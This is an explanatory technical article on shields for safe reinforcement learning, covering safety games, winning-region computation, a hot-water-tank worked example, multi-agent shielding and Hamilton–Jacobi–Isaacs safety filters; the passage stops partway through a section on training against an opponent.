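# Shields from safety games for reinforcement learning agents among uncooperative actors

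## Reinforcement learning, safety games and shields: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a safety violation. Many shields are derived from a game between the agent and everything it does not control. The designer works out the situations from which the agent can stay safe whatever its opponent does, and permits only the actions that keep it in those situations. The opponent represents other actors that need not cooperate, such as vehicles, people, robots or programs, as well as wind, friction and faulty sensors.

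### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. At each time step the agent observes the state and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy assigns an action to each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all future rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

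*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a survey by several of the method's developers, uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are the cells of a grid, some of which contain buildings, and the actions are the four compass directions. Because of a southwest wind, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p and northeast with probability 1 − p. The agent does not know p, so it has to learn what its actions do by flying.

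Subtracting reward for every crash cannot guarantee that such an agent is safe. During training, the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it and receiving the penalty. After training, an agent that maximises an expected sum will trade crashes against other terms in the sum. Suppose a short cut saves time worth g and carries a crash probability q, and each crash brings a penalty of c. The agent gains by taking the short cut whenever g is greater than q × c. With g = 1 and c = 100, it gains at any crash risk below one per cent. A larger c lowers the tolerated risk but never brings it to zero, and if every route carries some risk, a large enough c makes staying on the ground the best policy.

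This happens in practice, at least in small worlds. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a drone in a grid where the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing it at each step, with a penalty for hitting buildings. Without a shield, the drone settled on the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, where the risk of a collision was relatively high. For road traffic, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications. One check found the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and not driving equally, and compared that rate with the risk people accept. Most of the functions failed this check and two others. Thirteen of the publications also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, which can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a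 pedestrian who behaves unpredictably.

A policy that never failed in simulation may still crash in the field because the simulator differed from the world. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this gap as one reason to keep a shield in place at deployment. Training with a shield also does not ensure that the agent will be safe without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the paper that brought shields to learning agents, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) considered punishing the agent for each action the shield had to correct. They concluded that the final policy might still include unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

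### Safety properties and safety games

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs within a finite time, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "The tank never overflows" and "once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds" are safety properties. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, not a safety property, because after any finite time the drone might still arrive. With a deadline of thirty minutes, it becomes a safety property. When a property depends on the past, as the valve property does, the designer adds the relevant history to the state. Every safety property can then be expressed as a requirement never to enter an unsafe state.

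A safety game is a two-player game that the agent wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the opponent chooses the outcome from those possible under the adversary model. The adversary model is the set of behaviours that the shield's designer allows other actors and disturbances to show. The resulting infinite sequence of states is called a play. A strategy tells the agent what to do in each state, and it is a winning strategy if it keeps the play safe whatever the opponent chooses. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. The opponent can represent something without aims, such as wind, because a strategy that is safe against the worst gusts in the model is also safe against ordinary ones.

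The outcome of a safety game can depend on which player knows the other's move. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) have the controller move first, so the opponent sees its move before choosing. This order never helps the controller, because it can guarantee no better result by moving first than by replying. An agent that wins under this order therefore does not need to know in advance what others will do.

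An agent cannot stay safe just by refusing actions that would cause a crash in the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A rule that looked one step ahead would let the car continue until it was almost at the edge, when even full braking could not keep it from going over. The agent must therefore avoid every state from which the opponent (in this case, momentum) can force a crash later. Koenighofer and colleagues call these states dangerous, and call states in which the crash has already happened unsafe.

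The paper by Alshiekh and colleagues gives a numerical example of this planning ahead, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, the household draws 0 to 1, and each time the valve switches it must keep its new setting for three seconds. In the worst case, opening the valve adds 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres, even though the tank is still within its limits at 94 litres and most households would draw some water during those three seconds.

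An algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards from the unsafe states. In each state of that region, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the play in the region for every move the adversary model allows the opponent. At least one such action always exists, so an agent that starts in the region never runs out of permitted actions. The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks only actions that could lead out of the region. The safety guarantee holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the designer need not understand the learning algorithm.

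A shield can either provide a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it with a permitted one if necessary. Koenighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, but the same terms can also refer to when shielding begins. From here on, pre-shielding means shielding from the start of training, and post-shielding means adding the shield only after training is over.

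The real environment is usually too large or too little known to play the safety game on, so the designer plays it on an abstraction, a simplified model that must allow everything the real environment can do. The abstraction may otherwise be crude. For the water tank, it records little beyond the level and the valve. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins any play in which the environment does something the abstraction rules out. This is mathematically sensible, since no strategy can be expected to handle moves outside the rules, but it means the proof covers nothing that happens after such a move.

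### Known odds and allowed behaviours

An MDP assigns a probability to every outcome, while an adversarial environment specifies only which outcomes may occur. To turn an MDP into an adversarial environment, we remove the probabilities and let an opponent choose among the outcomes that had a probability above zero. In the drone example, the wind blew the drone northeast with probability 1 − p. In the adversarial version, the opponent has the wind blow it northeast whenever that would do the most harm.

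If the model of the environment includes probabilities, a shield can allow some risk instead of requiring certain safety. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can. Their shield permits the action if the risk is at or below a threshold, say 5 per cent within the next 15 steps. The step limit matters because small risks accumulate. A sensor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand steps, and over unlimited time it is certain to fail. Without a step limit, a probabilistic shield would therefore be almost as strict as an adversarial one.

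Treating the environment as an adversary can also lower the agent's reward. In the windy grid, Koenighofer and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent over a horizon of 20 steps. A threshold of zero has the same effect as treating the wind as an adversary, because it forbids every action from which some possible run of gusts leads to a crash. With that threshold, the drone flew all the way round the building and ended with a lower reward. The two looser shields let it pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and the agent learned faster than it did with no shield.

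The choice between a probabilistic and an adversarial model depends on where the probabilities would come from. For wind and sensor faults, they can be estimated from past data. Data on drivers at a junction exist too, but a driver may also react to the agent, whose behaviour changes as it learns, so past data may not predict what he will do. One reason Koenighofer and colleagues give for using the adversarial model is a lack of data from which to derive probabilities. A designer can also combine the two models in a stochastic multiplayer game, where chance determines some transitions and opponents determine others. Pranger and Könighofer's software supports such games.

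### From circuits to learning agents

The safety game dates back to 1962, when the logician Alonzo Church, who was studying digital circuits, asked how to construct a controller that meets its specification whatever inputs arrive. Büchi, Landweber and Rabin solved the problem over roughly the next decade, and it later arose in the control of factories and communication networks. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) reduced the search for a controller, which they called a supervisor, to finding the largest set of behaviours that is both legal and enforceable. A supervisor can prevent some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown, so it has to forbid the start if a later breakdown would lead to an illegal state.

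Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrated this with a cat and a mouse in a maze where every door can be shut except one used by the cat. The two animals must never share a room and must always be able to get back to where they started. The computed supervisor lets either animal move first. Once the cat has left its room, the doors confine the mouse, and once the mouse has left, they confine the cat. No supervisor that meets the two conditions gives the animals more freedom. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), this work was poorly received. One reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the paper. A more lasting objection concerned the size of the models. Ten machines with five states each make a model with about ten million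 states.

Tomlin and colleagues extended the game to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches of mode. In one of their examples, a platoon of automated vehicles follows another on a highway. The following platoon's controller has the gap and the relative speed as inputs, but not how the platoon ahead will accelerate or brake. It must keep the gap from closing for every acceleration of the platoon ahead within fixed bounds.

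Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), where it applied to hardware designs. Their example is a traffic-light controller, too complicated to verify, at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A small added circuit ensures that the two roads never both have green, that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that the right of way never changes without an interval of red on both. A circuit that always showed red would satisfy all of these rules, so besides being correct, a shield must deviate from the original design only when necessary and as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues then replaced the hardware design with a learning agent. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related idea, published in 2018, that uses a theorem prover instead of a game solver.

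Shields have since been studied more in theory than used in practice. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in June 2026 that reinforcement learning research had rarely applied them, which they blamed on missing software and the work of building models. Their Python library supplies the software, but users still have to build the models.

### Four views of the other actors

The hardest part of that model is other people and machines, and shield designers disagree about how to treat them. Some assume the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues consider every way the environment can evolve under their abstraction, and Tomlin and colleagues describe the environment's actions as "possibly hostile".

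Others assume that people and vehicles keep within set limits, an approach that attracts designers of automated cars and of robots that work among people. In an early example, the platoon ahead brakes no harder than a fixed maximum. Every game limits its opponent somehow, so this approach differs from worst-case design only in degree, but limits set by physics are much safer to rely on than those set by traffic rules or courtesy.

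A third group, led by Fulton and Platzer, keeps several models of the environment, discards any that observations contradict, and permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

The last group of shields relies on predictions. The probabilistic shields of Koenighofer and colleagues use estimated probabilities, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its estimates as new data come in.

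These views differ on four points, including the effect of a shield on learning and the timing of control. Koenighofer and colleagues found that a drone that had to avoid a second, hostile drone learned its task in a fraction of the time when shielded, but they warn that a restrictive shield can keep an agent from the experience it needs. Learning algorithms that converge on an ordinary MDP still converge under a fixed shield. On timing, Tomlin and colleagues work in continuous time, where a controller can respond at any instant, whereas a learning agent decides once per control period and holds its action until the next decision, during which the opponent may keep moving.

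The remaining two questions concern errors in the adversary model. If another actor does something the model excludes, it is unclear how much of the guarantee survives, and a proof that counts such plays as won does not show that passengers would be safe. Designers also disagree about whether a runtime check can detect the broken assumption early enough for a fallback controller to take over while there is still room to brake or land.

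## Assuming the worst of other actors: shields from finite games

### Why assume the worst

A person's top speed is much easier to know than where he will step next, which may depend on what the robot beside him does. A shield computed from a finite safety game needs only the top speed. It needs no data on how people have behaved, so it can protect the agent from the first step of training. It stays valid when people change their habits or react to the robot, and even when someone studies the robot to make it crash, because the game already includes every move they can make.

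The pessimism is also confined to safety. The game determines which actions the agent may take, and the agent then learns from how others actually behave which of those actions earn the most reward. If pedestrians nearly always step aside for a delivery robot, the shield still stops the robot from relying on this, but the robot can learn that the crowded street is usually the faster route. An earlier method, presented by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, was pessimistic about reward too. Its agent also learned inside a winning strategy, but it sought the best reward it could guarantee against an opponent trying to minimise that reward.

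In a small example, Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid while an adversary tried to catch it. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. According to them, the worst-case computation spared it from learning to evade the adversary by trial and error.

### From a specification to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues begin with two automata. An automaton is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. At each time step, these two read the agent's action and a label, which records the part of the environment that matters for safety, such as the water level in the 100-litre hot-water tank.

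The safety automaton moves to an error state when the agent violates the specification. For the tank, the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to track how long the valve has been open or closed. Six states are enough for this, three for an open valve (one second, two seconds, and three or more) and the same three for a closed valve.

The abstraction describes what the environment can do. For the tank, it has 100 states, one for each litre. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 flow out each second, so the level rises by 0 to 2 litres. When the valve is closed, the level falls by 0 to 1 litre each second. Any other change sends the abstraction to its own error state.

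The game runs both automata in parallel, so each game state pairs one state from each. The tank gives 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for all violations of the specification and another for all violations of the abstraction, which count as wins for the agent, bringing the total to 602. In each round, the environment chooses the label and then the agent chooses an action. The agent therefore sees the current water level but must set the valve before it knows how much water the household will draw in the next second.

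To find the winning region W, the algorithm starts with every safe state and removes the losing ones in rounds. Writing δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows g when the environment shows label l and the agent takes action a, each round computes

W₀ = all safe states,

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states g in Wᵢ such that for every label l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ.

The first round removes states from which the environment can force a violation in one step, the second removes those from which it can force one in two steps, and so on. The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states and removed states are never added back.

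The computation takes time linear in the number of transitions, according to *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023). *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the equivalent bound of states times actions. A program achieves this speed by recording each state's predecessors. When it removes a state, it rechecks only those predecessors, so it handles each transition once.

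### Working out the water tank

The tank is safe when its level, in whole litres, is between 1 and 99. In the first round, the algorithm removes the states where the level is 1 and the valve has been closed for one or two seconds, because the valve has to stay closed for at least one more second and the household could draw the last litre. It also removes the states where the level is 98 or 99 and the valve has been open for one or two seconds, because another second could add two litres.

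The second round removes level 2 with the valve closed for one second, because a second later the tank could be at level 1 with the valve still locked. It removes levels 96 and 97 with the valve open for one second for the corresponding reason. The third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

What remains is a set of rules for the moments when the valve is free to move:

| Valve setting so far | Action | Levels where the shield permits it | Worst case at the limit |
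|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Open | 1 to 93 | 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Keep closed | 2 to 99 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Close | 4 to 99 | 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Keep open | 1 to 97 | 97 + 2 = 99 |

The first row gives the limit of 93 litres for opening the valve. At level 1 with the valve closed, opening is the only permitted action, and the valve must then stay open until the level reaches at least 4, because closing it at level 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Keeping the valve open until then is safe because an open valve never lowers the level. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent may open or close the valve whenever it is free to switch, so it can learn which levels take the least energy to heat. Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second.

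### Before or after the agent's choice

Once the algorithm has found W, the permitted actions in state g with label l are all actions a for which δ(g, l, a) lies in W. If the shield restricts the actions before the agent chooses, the learning algorithm must handle a list of actions that changes from step to step.

A shield that acts after the agent has chosen must replace every blocked action with a substitute, which is arbitrary but fixed for each situation. With two valve settings, only one substitute is possible, but a car might either brake or turn, and the two are equally good in the game if both keep the car in W. To make the substitute less arbitrary, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked permitted action and picks its own only if none of the ranked actions is permitted. Such a shield also works with a policy that has finished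 learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

### Two proofs and a single best strategy

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first, correctness, means that every sequence of events the environment, the shield and the agent can produce satisfies the specification, and that the shield always permits at least one action. This follows from how W is constructed. The agent starts in W, since otherwise no shield exists. Every state in W has, for every label, an action that leads back into W, and the shield permits only such actions. The specification can be violated in a state in W only if the environment has already violated the abstraction, which cannot happen if the abstraction is sound.

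Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. This is hard to prove because a blocked action might be harmless in the real environment. For example, opening the valve at 94 litres could be safe if the household always has a tap running. The proof therefore constructs another environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which every development the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the shield blocks an action, the opponent could respond to it by forcing a violation within finitely many steps. In the constructed environment, the opponent's moves can occur by chance, so taking the action would carry some risk of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

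So the shield interferes as little as possible only relative to the designer's abstraction. A careless abstraction yields a shield that is provably minimal but still blocks many actions. The designer has to rule out behavior that the other actors will never show, and every exclusion has to be true.

Safety games are special in having a most permissive winning strategy. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, call one strategy larger than another if it allows every play the other does. In a safety game, the largest, or most permissive, winning strategy is to allow any move that stays in the winning region. No winning strategy can let a play leave that region, because the opponent can force a loss from any state outside it. The largest strategy is unique, since any two would allow exactly the same plays. It also needs no memory, because the moves it permits depend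 only on the current state of the game.

Games with liveness objectives generally have no largest winning strategy, meaning one that allows every winning plan. For example, a robot that must eventually leave a room can wait one step, ten or a million before leaving, and each of those plans wins. A strategy that allowed all of them would have to permit waiting at every step, so the robot could wait forever. Any winning strategy can therefore be extended to allow a slightly longer wait. Bernet and colleagues prove in general that if a game has a largest winning strategy, then it is essentially a safety game, and that strategy consists of staying in the winning region.

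A designer can get around this by setting a deadline, but a tight deadline lowers the guaranteed reward and a loose one slows learning. Wen and colleagues measured both effects on a 3×3 grid, where a robot had to avoid another robot and keep returning to either of two corners. They limited the number of moves between visits, which turned the task into a safety game, and then relaxed the limit in stages. With a limit of 4, the learned policy guaranteed a discounted reward of 8.09, and with a limit of 20 it guaranteed 9.86, close to the upper bound of 10. Learning took about 10 seconds with the lower limit and 276 seconds with the higher one, because each extra permitted move adds states to the game.

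### A moving opponent in a grid

The water tank has only a figurative opponent, but Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields in a setting with a second robot. On a grid of 15 by 9 cells, the learning robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting the walls or the other robot, which circled the centre. The shield took 0.6 seconds to compute, and the shielded robot never collided during training. Of the shields they compared, only the one that accepted a ranking of three actions and gave no penalty for corrections led the robot to the best path.

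This is a weaker test of worst-case design than it seems, because the other robot followed a fixed circuit. Alshiekh and colleagues describe their abstraction as precise. If it records the robot's route exactly, the robot has no choices in the game, and the shield only has to account for timing.

The opponent in the first experiment by Wen and colleagues had more freedom. Two robots took turns on a square grid. The outside robot had to move to any neighbouring cell, and the agent's robot could move or stay. The winning strategy is never to end a turn in a cell next to the other robot, and the agent can always follow it. If the two robots are side by side, any step away or sideways puts them at least two moves apart, and some such step is always available, even from a corner. If they are two moves apart, the agent can stay put. It can keep this up for ever whatever the opponent does, a guarantee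 that no amount of data about past opponents could provide.

### Several learners under one shield

When several learning agents share a space, the designer can decide which side of the safety game the others are on. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) puts them all on the same side. Its centralised shield checks the joint action, the combination of all the agents' choices, and corrects it if it is unsafe. In the paper's example, a blue robot is on the left of a six-cell corridor and an orange one is on the right. If they are in neighbouring cells and orange tries to move left while blue stays, the shield changes the pair of actions to "stay, stay" and gives orange a small penalty. The shield must intervene only when necessary and change the actions of as few agents as possible.

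The numbers of joint actions and joint positions grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on the grid maps they used.

Their factored shields divide the map instead. Each shield covers one block of cells, for example 3 by 3, and is responsible for whichever agents are inside it. To cross a border, an agent must ask to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both approve. Because the neighbouring shield may block a departure, each shield never lets an agent move into an occupied cell until the occupant has left.

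With four agents, this arrangement prevented all collisions during 20,000 training episodes in either of two navigation tasks. Without a shield, agents using the same learning algorithm collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. On the two-agent maps, both kinds of shield prevented every collision, while unshielded agents still collided occasionally after 1,000 training episodes. The factored shields reduced performance because agents wait at borders. On one map, the average reward was 38, compared with 74 with the centralised shield.

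*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) argues that factored shields help only if few agents ever meet. If ten robots crowd into one block, the shield for that block has the original problem again. The paper instead uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield assumes certain behavior from the other agents, and their shields enforce that behavior.

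All of these shields require the other agents' positions, but those in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) do not. Each agent has its own shield, sees only its surroundings and exchanges no messages. The shields must give each agent a set of actions such that any combination of choices from these sets is safe. This rules out some safe combinations. If two robots stand on either side of an empty cell and each can enter it or stay, three of the four combinations are safe. Without communication, one of the robots must be barred from entering, which leaves only two.

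Because an agent sees only part of the map, its shield tracks every situation that fits its observations and permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them. When no such action exists, Yang and Yoshida call it a shield failure. A shield that knows the full state of the game always has an action to permit, which is half of the correctness property, but a shield with a partial view loses this guarantee. Yang and Yoshida tested agents that chose at random among their permitted actions on grids of at most 5 by 5 cells. On a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, two shielded agents that could see two cells ahead both reached their targets in 93 per cent of runs and never collided, while agents without a shield collided in 73 per cent of runs. With three agents that could see only one cell ahead, the same kind of shield failed in 41 per cent of runs. Widening their view to two cells cut this to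 2 per cent.

A more cautious shield in the same experiments never failed and never allowed a collision, but it mostly kept the agents from moving. Two agents on the 4×4 grid reached the targets in only about one run in twenty.

### When the others are not under the shield

The zero collisions in these experiments depended on every agent obeying a shield. A centralised shield can hold both robots still because it controls both. Yang and Yoshida's sets of actions are safe in combination only if each agent picks from its own set. A cyclist, a competitor's robot or a person in a hurry doesn't obey a shield, so the designer has to treat their actions as the opponent's moves in the game.

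If both robots in the corridor are under one shield, every arrangement in which they occupy different cells is winning, because both can always stay where they are. If orange is instead an outsider that may move as it pleases, it can keep walking left until blue, which cannot get past it, is against the wall and gets hit. No position in the corridor is then winning, so no shield exists.

On the open grid of Wen and colleagues, the agent could always dodge the other robot because it had room to step sideways and could respond to each of the other robot's moves. Whether a worst-case shield is possible therefore depends on how much space the agent has and how fast it is compared with the others. On a map with both a corridor and an open hall, the shield would keep the robot out of the corridor whenever an outsider was close enough to trap it there. This precaution is sensible against a vandal,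 but in a hospital, where staff walk the corridors all day and nearly always step around a robot, it may keep the robot from doing its job.

This is the strongest objection to assuming the worst, and it concerns usefulness more than safety. A designer who accepts it has to rule out some of the opponent's moves, for instance by assuming that nobody will walk into a robot that is standing still. The guarantee then depends on people behaving as assumed, as well as on what they are able to do.

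### The cost of large state spaces

Solving a game takes time in proportion to its size, but each element the designer adds multiplies that size. Two robots on a 10×10 grid can occupy 10,000 combinations of cells, and four can occupy 100 million. In practice the time can grow even faster than the number of states. Wen and colleagues needed 0.1 seconds to extract the permissive strategy from a game with 120 states on a 3×3 grid, and 300 seconds for one with 19,440 states on a 10×10 grid, so the time grew 3,000-fold while the number of states grew 162-fold. A faster machine than their laptop, which is more than a decade old, would shorten these times but not change the rate of growth.

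The usual remedy is to leave things out of the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a car in a world of 480 by 480 pixels, but its shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent learned from images of the screen while the shield tracked depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board. This works well when safety depends on a few quantities. In a crowd, any person might step in front of the robot, so the abstraction cannot leave anyone out.

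Another remedy is to divide the model into parts. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) computes the parts' shields in parallel and exchanges information between them about the states and actions where the parts connect. The gain depends on finding places to divide the model, which is easier in a building with doors than at a busy junction.

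Continuous quantities make the problem worse, because the designer must divide them into intervals before a finite game can include them. Two cars, each described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed, make eight variables. With twenty intervals for each variable, the game has 25.6 billion states, yet on a hundred-metre stretch of road, positions up to five metres apart can still fall in the same interval.

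## Assuming the worst in continuous time: Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs filters

A finite game treats all the points inside one interval alike. Cars, drones and walking robots move continuously, so control engineers usually compute instead the safety margin the agent can guarantee from each state, whatever the opponent does. The winning region is the set of states where this margin is zero or more. Engineers find the margin by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, named in part after Rufus Isaacs, who founded the mathematical theory of pursuit and evasion in the 1950s.

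### The game and its value

The state x contains quantities such as positions, speeds and angles, and it changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, u, d). The controller chooses u from a set U, and the opponent chooses the disturbance d from a set D. D is the adversary model. It can contain gusts of wind, errors in the equations or the velocities a pedestrian might have. The function h(x) gives the safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a state is safe if h(x) is at least zero. The safety value function is

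V(x, t) = max over control policies, min over disturbance policies, of the lowest h reached between time t and the horizon T.

Unlike a sum of rewards, V keeps only the worst moment, so nothing can make up for a crash.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, write the equation for V, known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) variational inequality, as

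min { h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x).

The term h − V is the difference between the current margin and the lowest margin to come. It cannot be negative, because the minimum that defines V includes the present moment. The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes only because less time remains. The sum of these two rates is the total rate at which V changes when both players play optimally.

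Because the outer minimum is zero, both terms are nonnegative and at least one is zero. Where V is below h, the worst moment is still ahead, and V stays constant until then. Where V equals h, the worst moment is now, and the controller can keep the margin from shrinking. If the robot can escape equally well to the left or right of a post, V has a kink there and no slope, so we use a generalised solution called a viscosity solution.

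Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin put the equation in time-dependent form for such games in their 2005 paper *A time-dependent Hamilton–Jacobi formulation of reachable sets for continuous dynamic games*. A program solves it backwards from the horizon, much as the algorithm for finite games works backwards from the unsafe states.

### Who may react to whom

The order max_u min_d lets the opponent see u before picking d, as in the game of Tomlin and colleagues. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this an "informational advantage" for the disturbance in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. The opponent knows the current control but not later ones, and the controller can respond to the resulting state at the next instant.

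The order in which u and d are chosen often makes no difference. If they enter f as separate terms, as in ẋ = u + d, each player's best choice is the same whoever moves first. The order matters when u and d interact. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a toy car whose steering may reverse at any moment, so a command to turn right can turn the car left. A controller that knew the sign in advance could always steer away from an obstacle, but one that has to choose first gets the worse of the two turns, so driving straight may be safest near an obstacle.

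### From the value to a filter

V often stops depending on time once the horizon is long enough. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) computes V for a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles, and V stops changing after half a second. Beyond that horizon, the blimp either has time to avoid an obstacle or is already too close. The designer can then drop t and build a filter from V(x) alone.

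While V is above zero, any control is acceptable for an instant, because V changes continuously and cannot jump below zero. When V reaches zero, it must not fall any further. The filter can prevent this with the control that maximises the worst-case change in V,

u*(x) = the u that maximises min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d),

because the inequality guarantees that this maximum is not negative. The filter therefore leaves the learned controller alone as long as V(x) is above a threshold, and otherwise applies u*(x). In theory the threshold is zero.

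Engineers call this rule least restrictive because it interferes only at the edge of the winning region. It is stricter there than a maximally permissive shield, since it imposes one control even when several would keep V from falling.

### A one-dimensional example

A person walks towards a robot with open floor behind it. Let x be the distance between them, minus the clearance the robot must keep, so that h(x) = x. The robot can change x at a rate u between −1 and 1 metre per second, where 1 is full retreat. The person can change it at a rate d between −0.5 and 0.5. Then ẋ = u + d, and if the robot retreats at full speed, x grows by at least 0.5 metres per second. The robot can therefore always keep its current distance, so V(x) = x. In the inequality, h − V is 0 and the other term is 0.5, so the smaller is zero, as required.

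The filter lets the learned controller drive freely until x reaches the threshold, then commands full retreat. At the edge, any retreat at 0.5 metres per second or faster would also be safe. If the robot decides every 0.1 seconds, the gap to the person can shrink by 0.15 metres between decisions, so the threshold must be at least 0.15 metres instead of zero.

Now suppose the person can walk at 1.5 metres per second. Even if the robot retreats at full speed, the person can close the gap by 0.5 metres every second, and the solution becomes V(x, t) = x − 0.5(T − t). A robot with 1 metre to spare is guaranteed safe for two seconds, and one with 5 metres for ten seconds. As the horizon grows, V falls without limit, so no distance is safe for ever and the winning region is empty.

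In the first case V was simply the current margin. This changes when the agent has momentum. Take a car with speed v at a distance x from an obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, but a slope or a wet road can add or take away up to 1. Then

V(x, v) = x − v²/8.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 50 metres to stop in the worst case, 10 more than on a perfect road. At a distance of 60 metres, its current margin is 60 but its value V is 10. The slopes of V are 1 for distance and −v/4 for speed, so V changes at the rate −v − (v/4)(u + d). Full braking (u = −5) against the worst road (d = 1) makes this rate zero, so V stays at 10 and the car stops with 10 metres to spare.

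### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The standard way to solve the HJI inequality is to store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points for each state variable, a six-variable problem has 100⁶ = 10¹² grid points. At four bytes per point, one copy of V takes 4 terabytes. A computer that updated 100 million points per second would need almost three hours for one step backwards in time, and about four months for a thousand steps.

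Borquez and colleagues used a grid of 81 × 81 × 41 × 21 points, about 5.6 million, for the blimp's position and heading. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six dimensions.

Careful modelling helps a little. If the only concern is whether two cars on an open plane collide, the designer can describe one car's position and heading relative to the other, which cuts the eight state variables to five and leaves 10¹⁰ cells. If the road has edges, absolute positions matter again. A walking robot with 36 state variables would need 10⁷² cells, too many for any faster computer to handle.

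A neural network can store V without a grid. For a rocket with six state variables, Borquez and colleagues trained one to satisfy the inequality at sampled states. Training took about two hours on a single graphics card. They used further samples to compute a bound on the network's error that holds with high confidence. This bound is weaker than a proof that covers every state, and the method still needs the equations of motion.

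### Training against an opponent

Reinforcement learning can estimate V from simulated experience, without equations. In discrete time, with x′ as the next state, the safety value satisfies

V(x) = min { h(x), max_u min_d V(x′) }.

Ordinary reinforcement learning solves a similar equation by applying it over and over, and its discount factor shrinks the errors each time. This equation has no discount factor, so Li and colleagues add one:

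V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min { h(x), max_u min_d V(x′) }.

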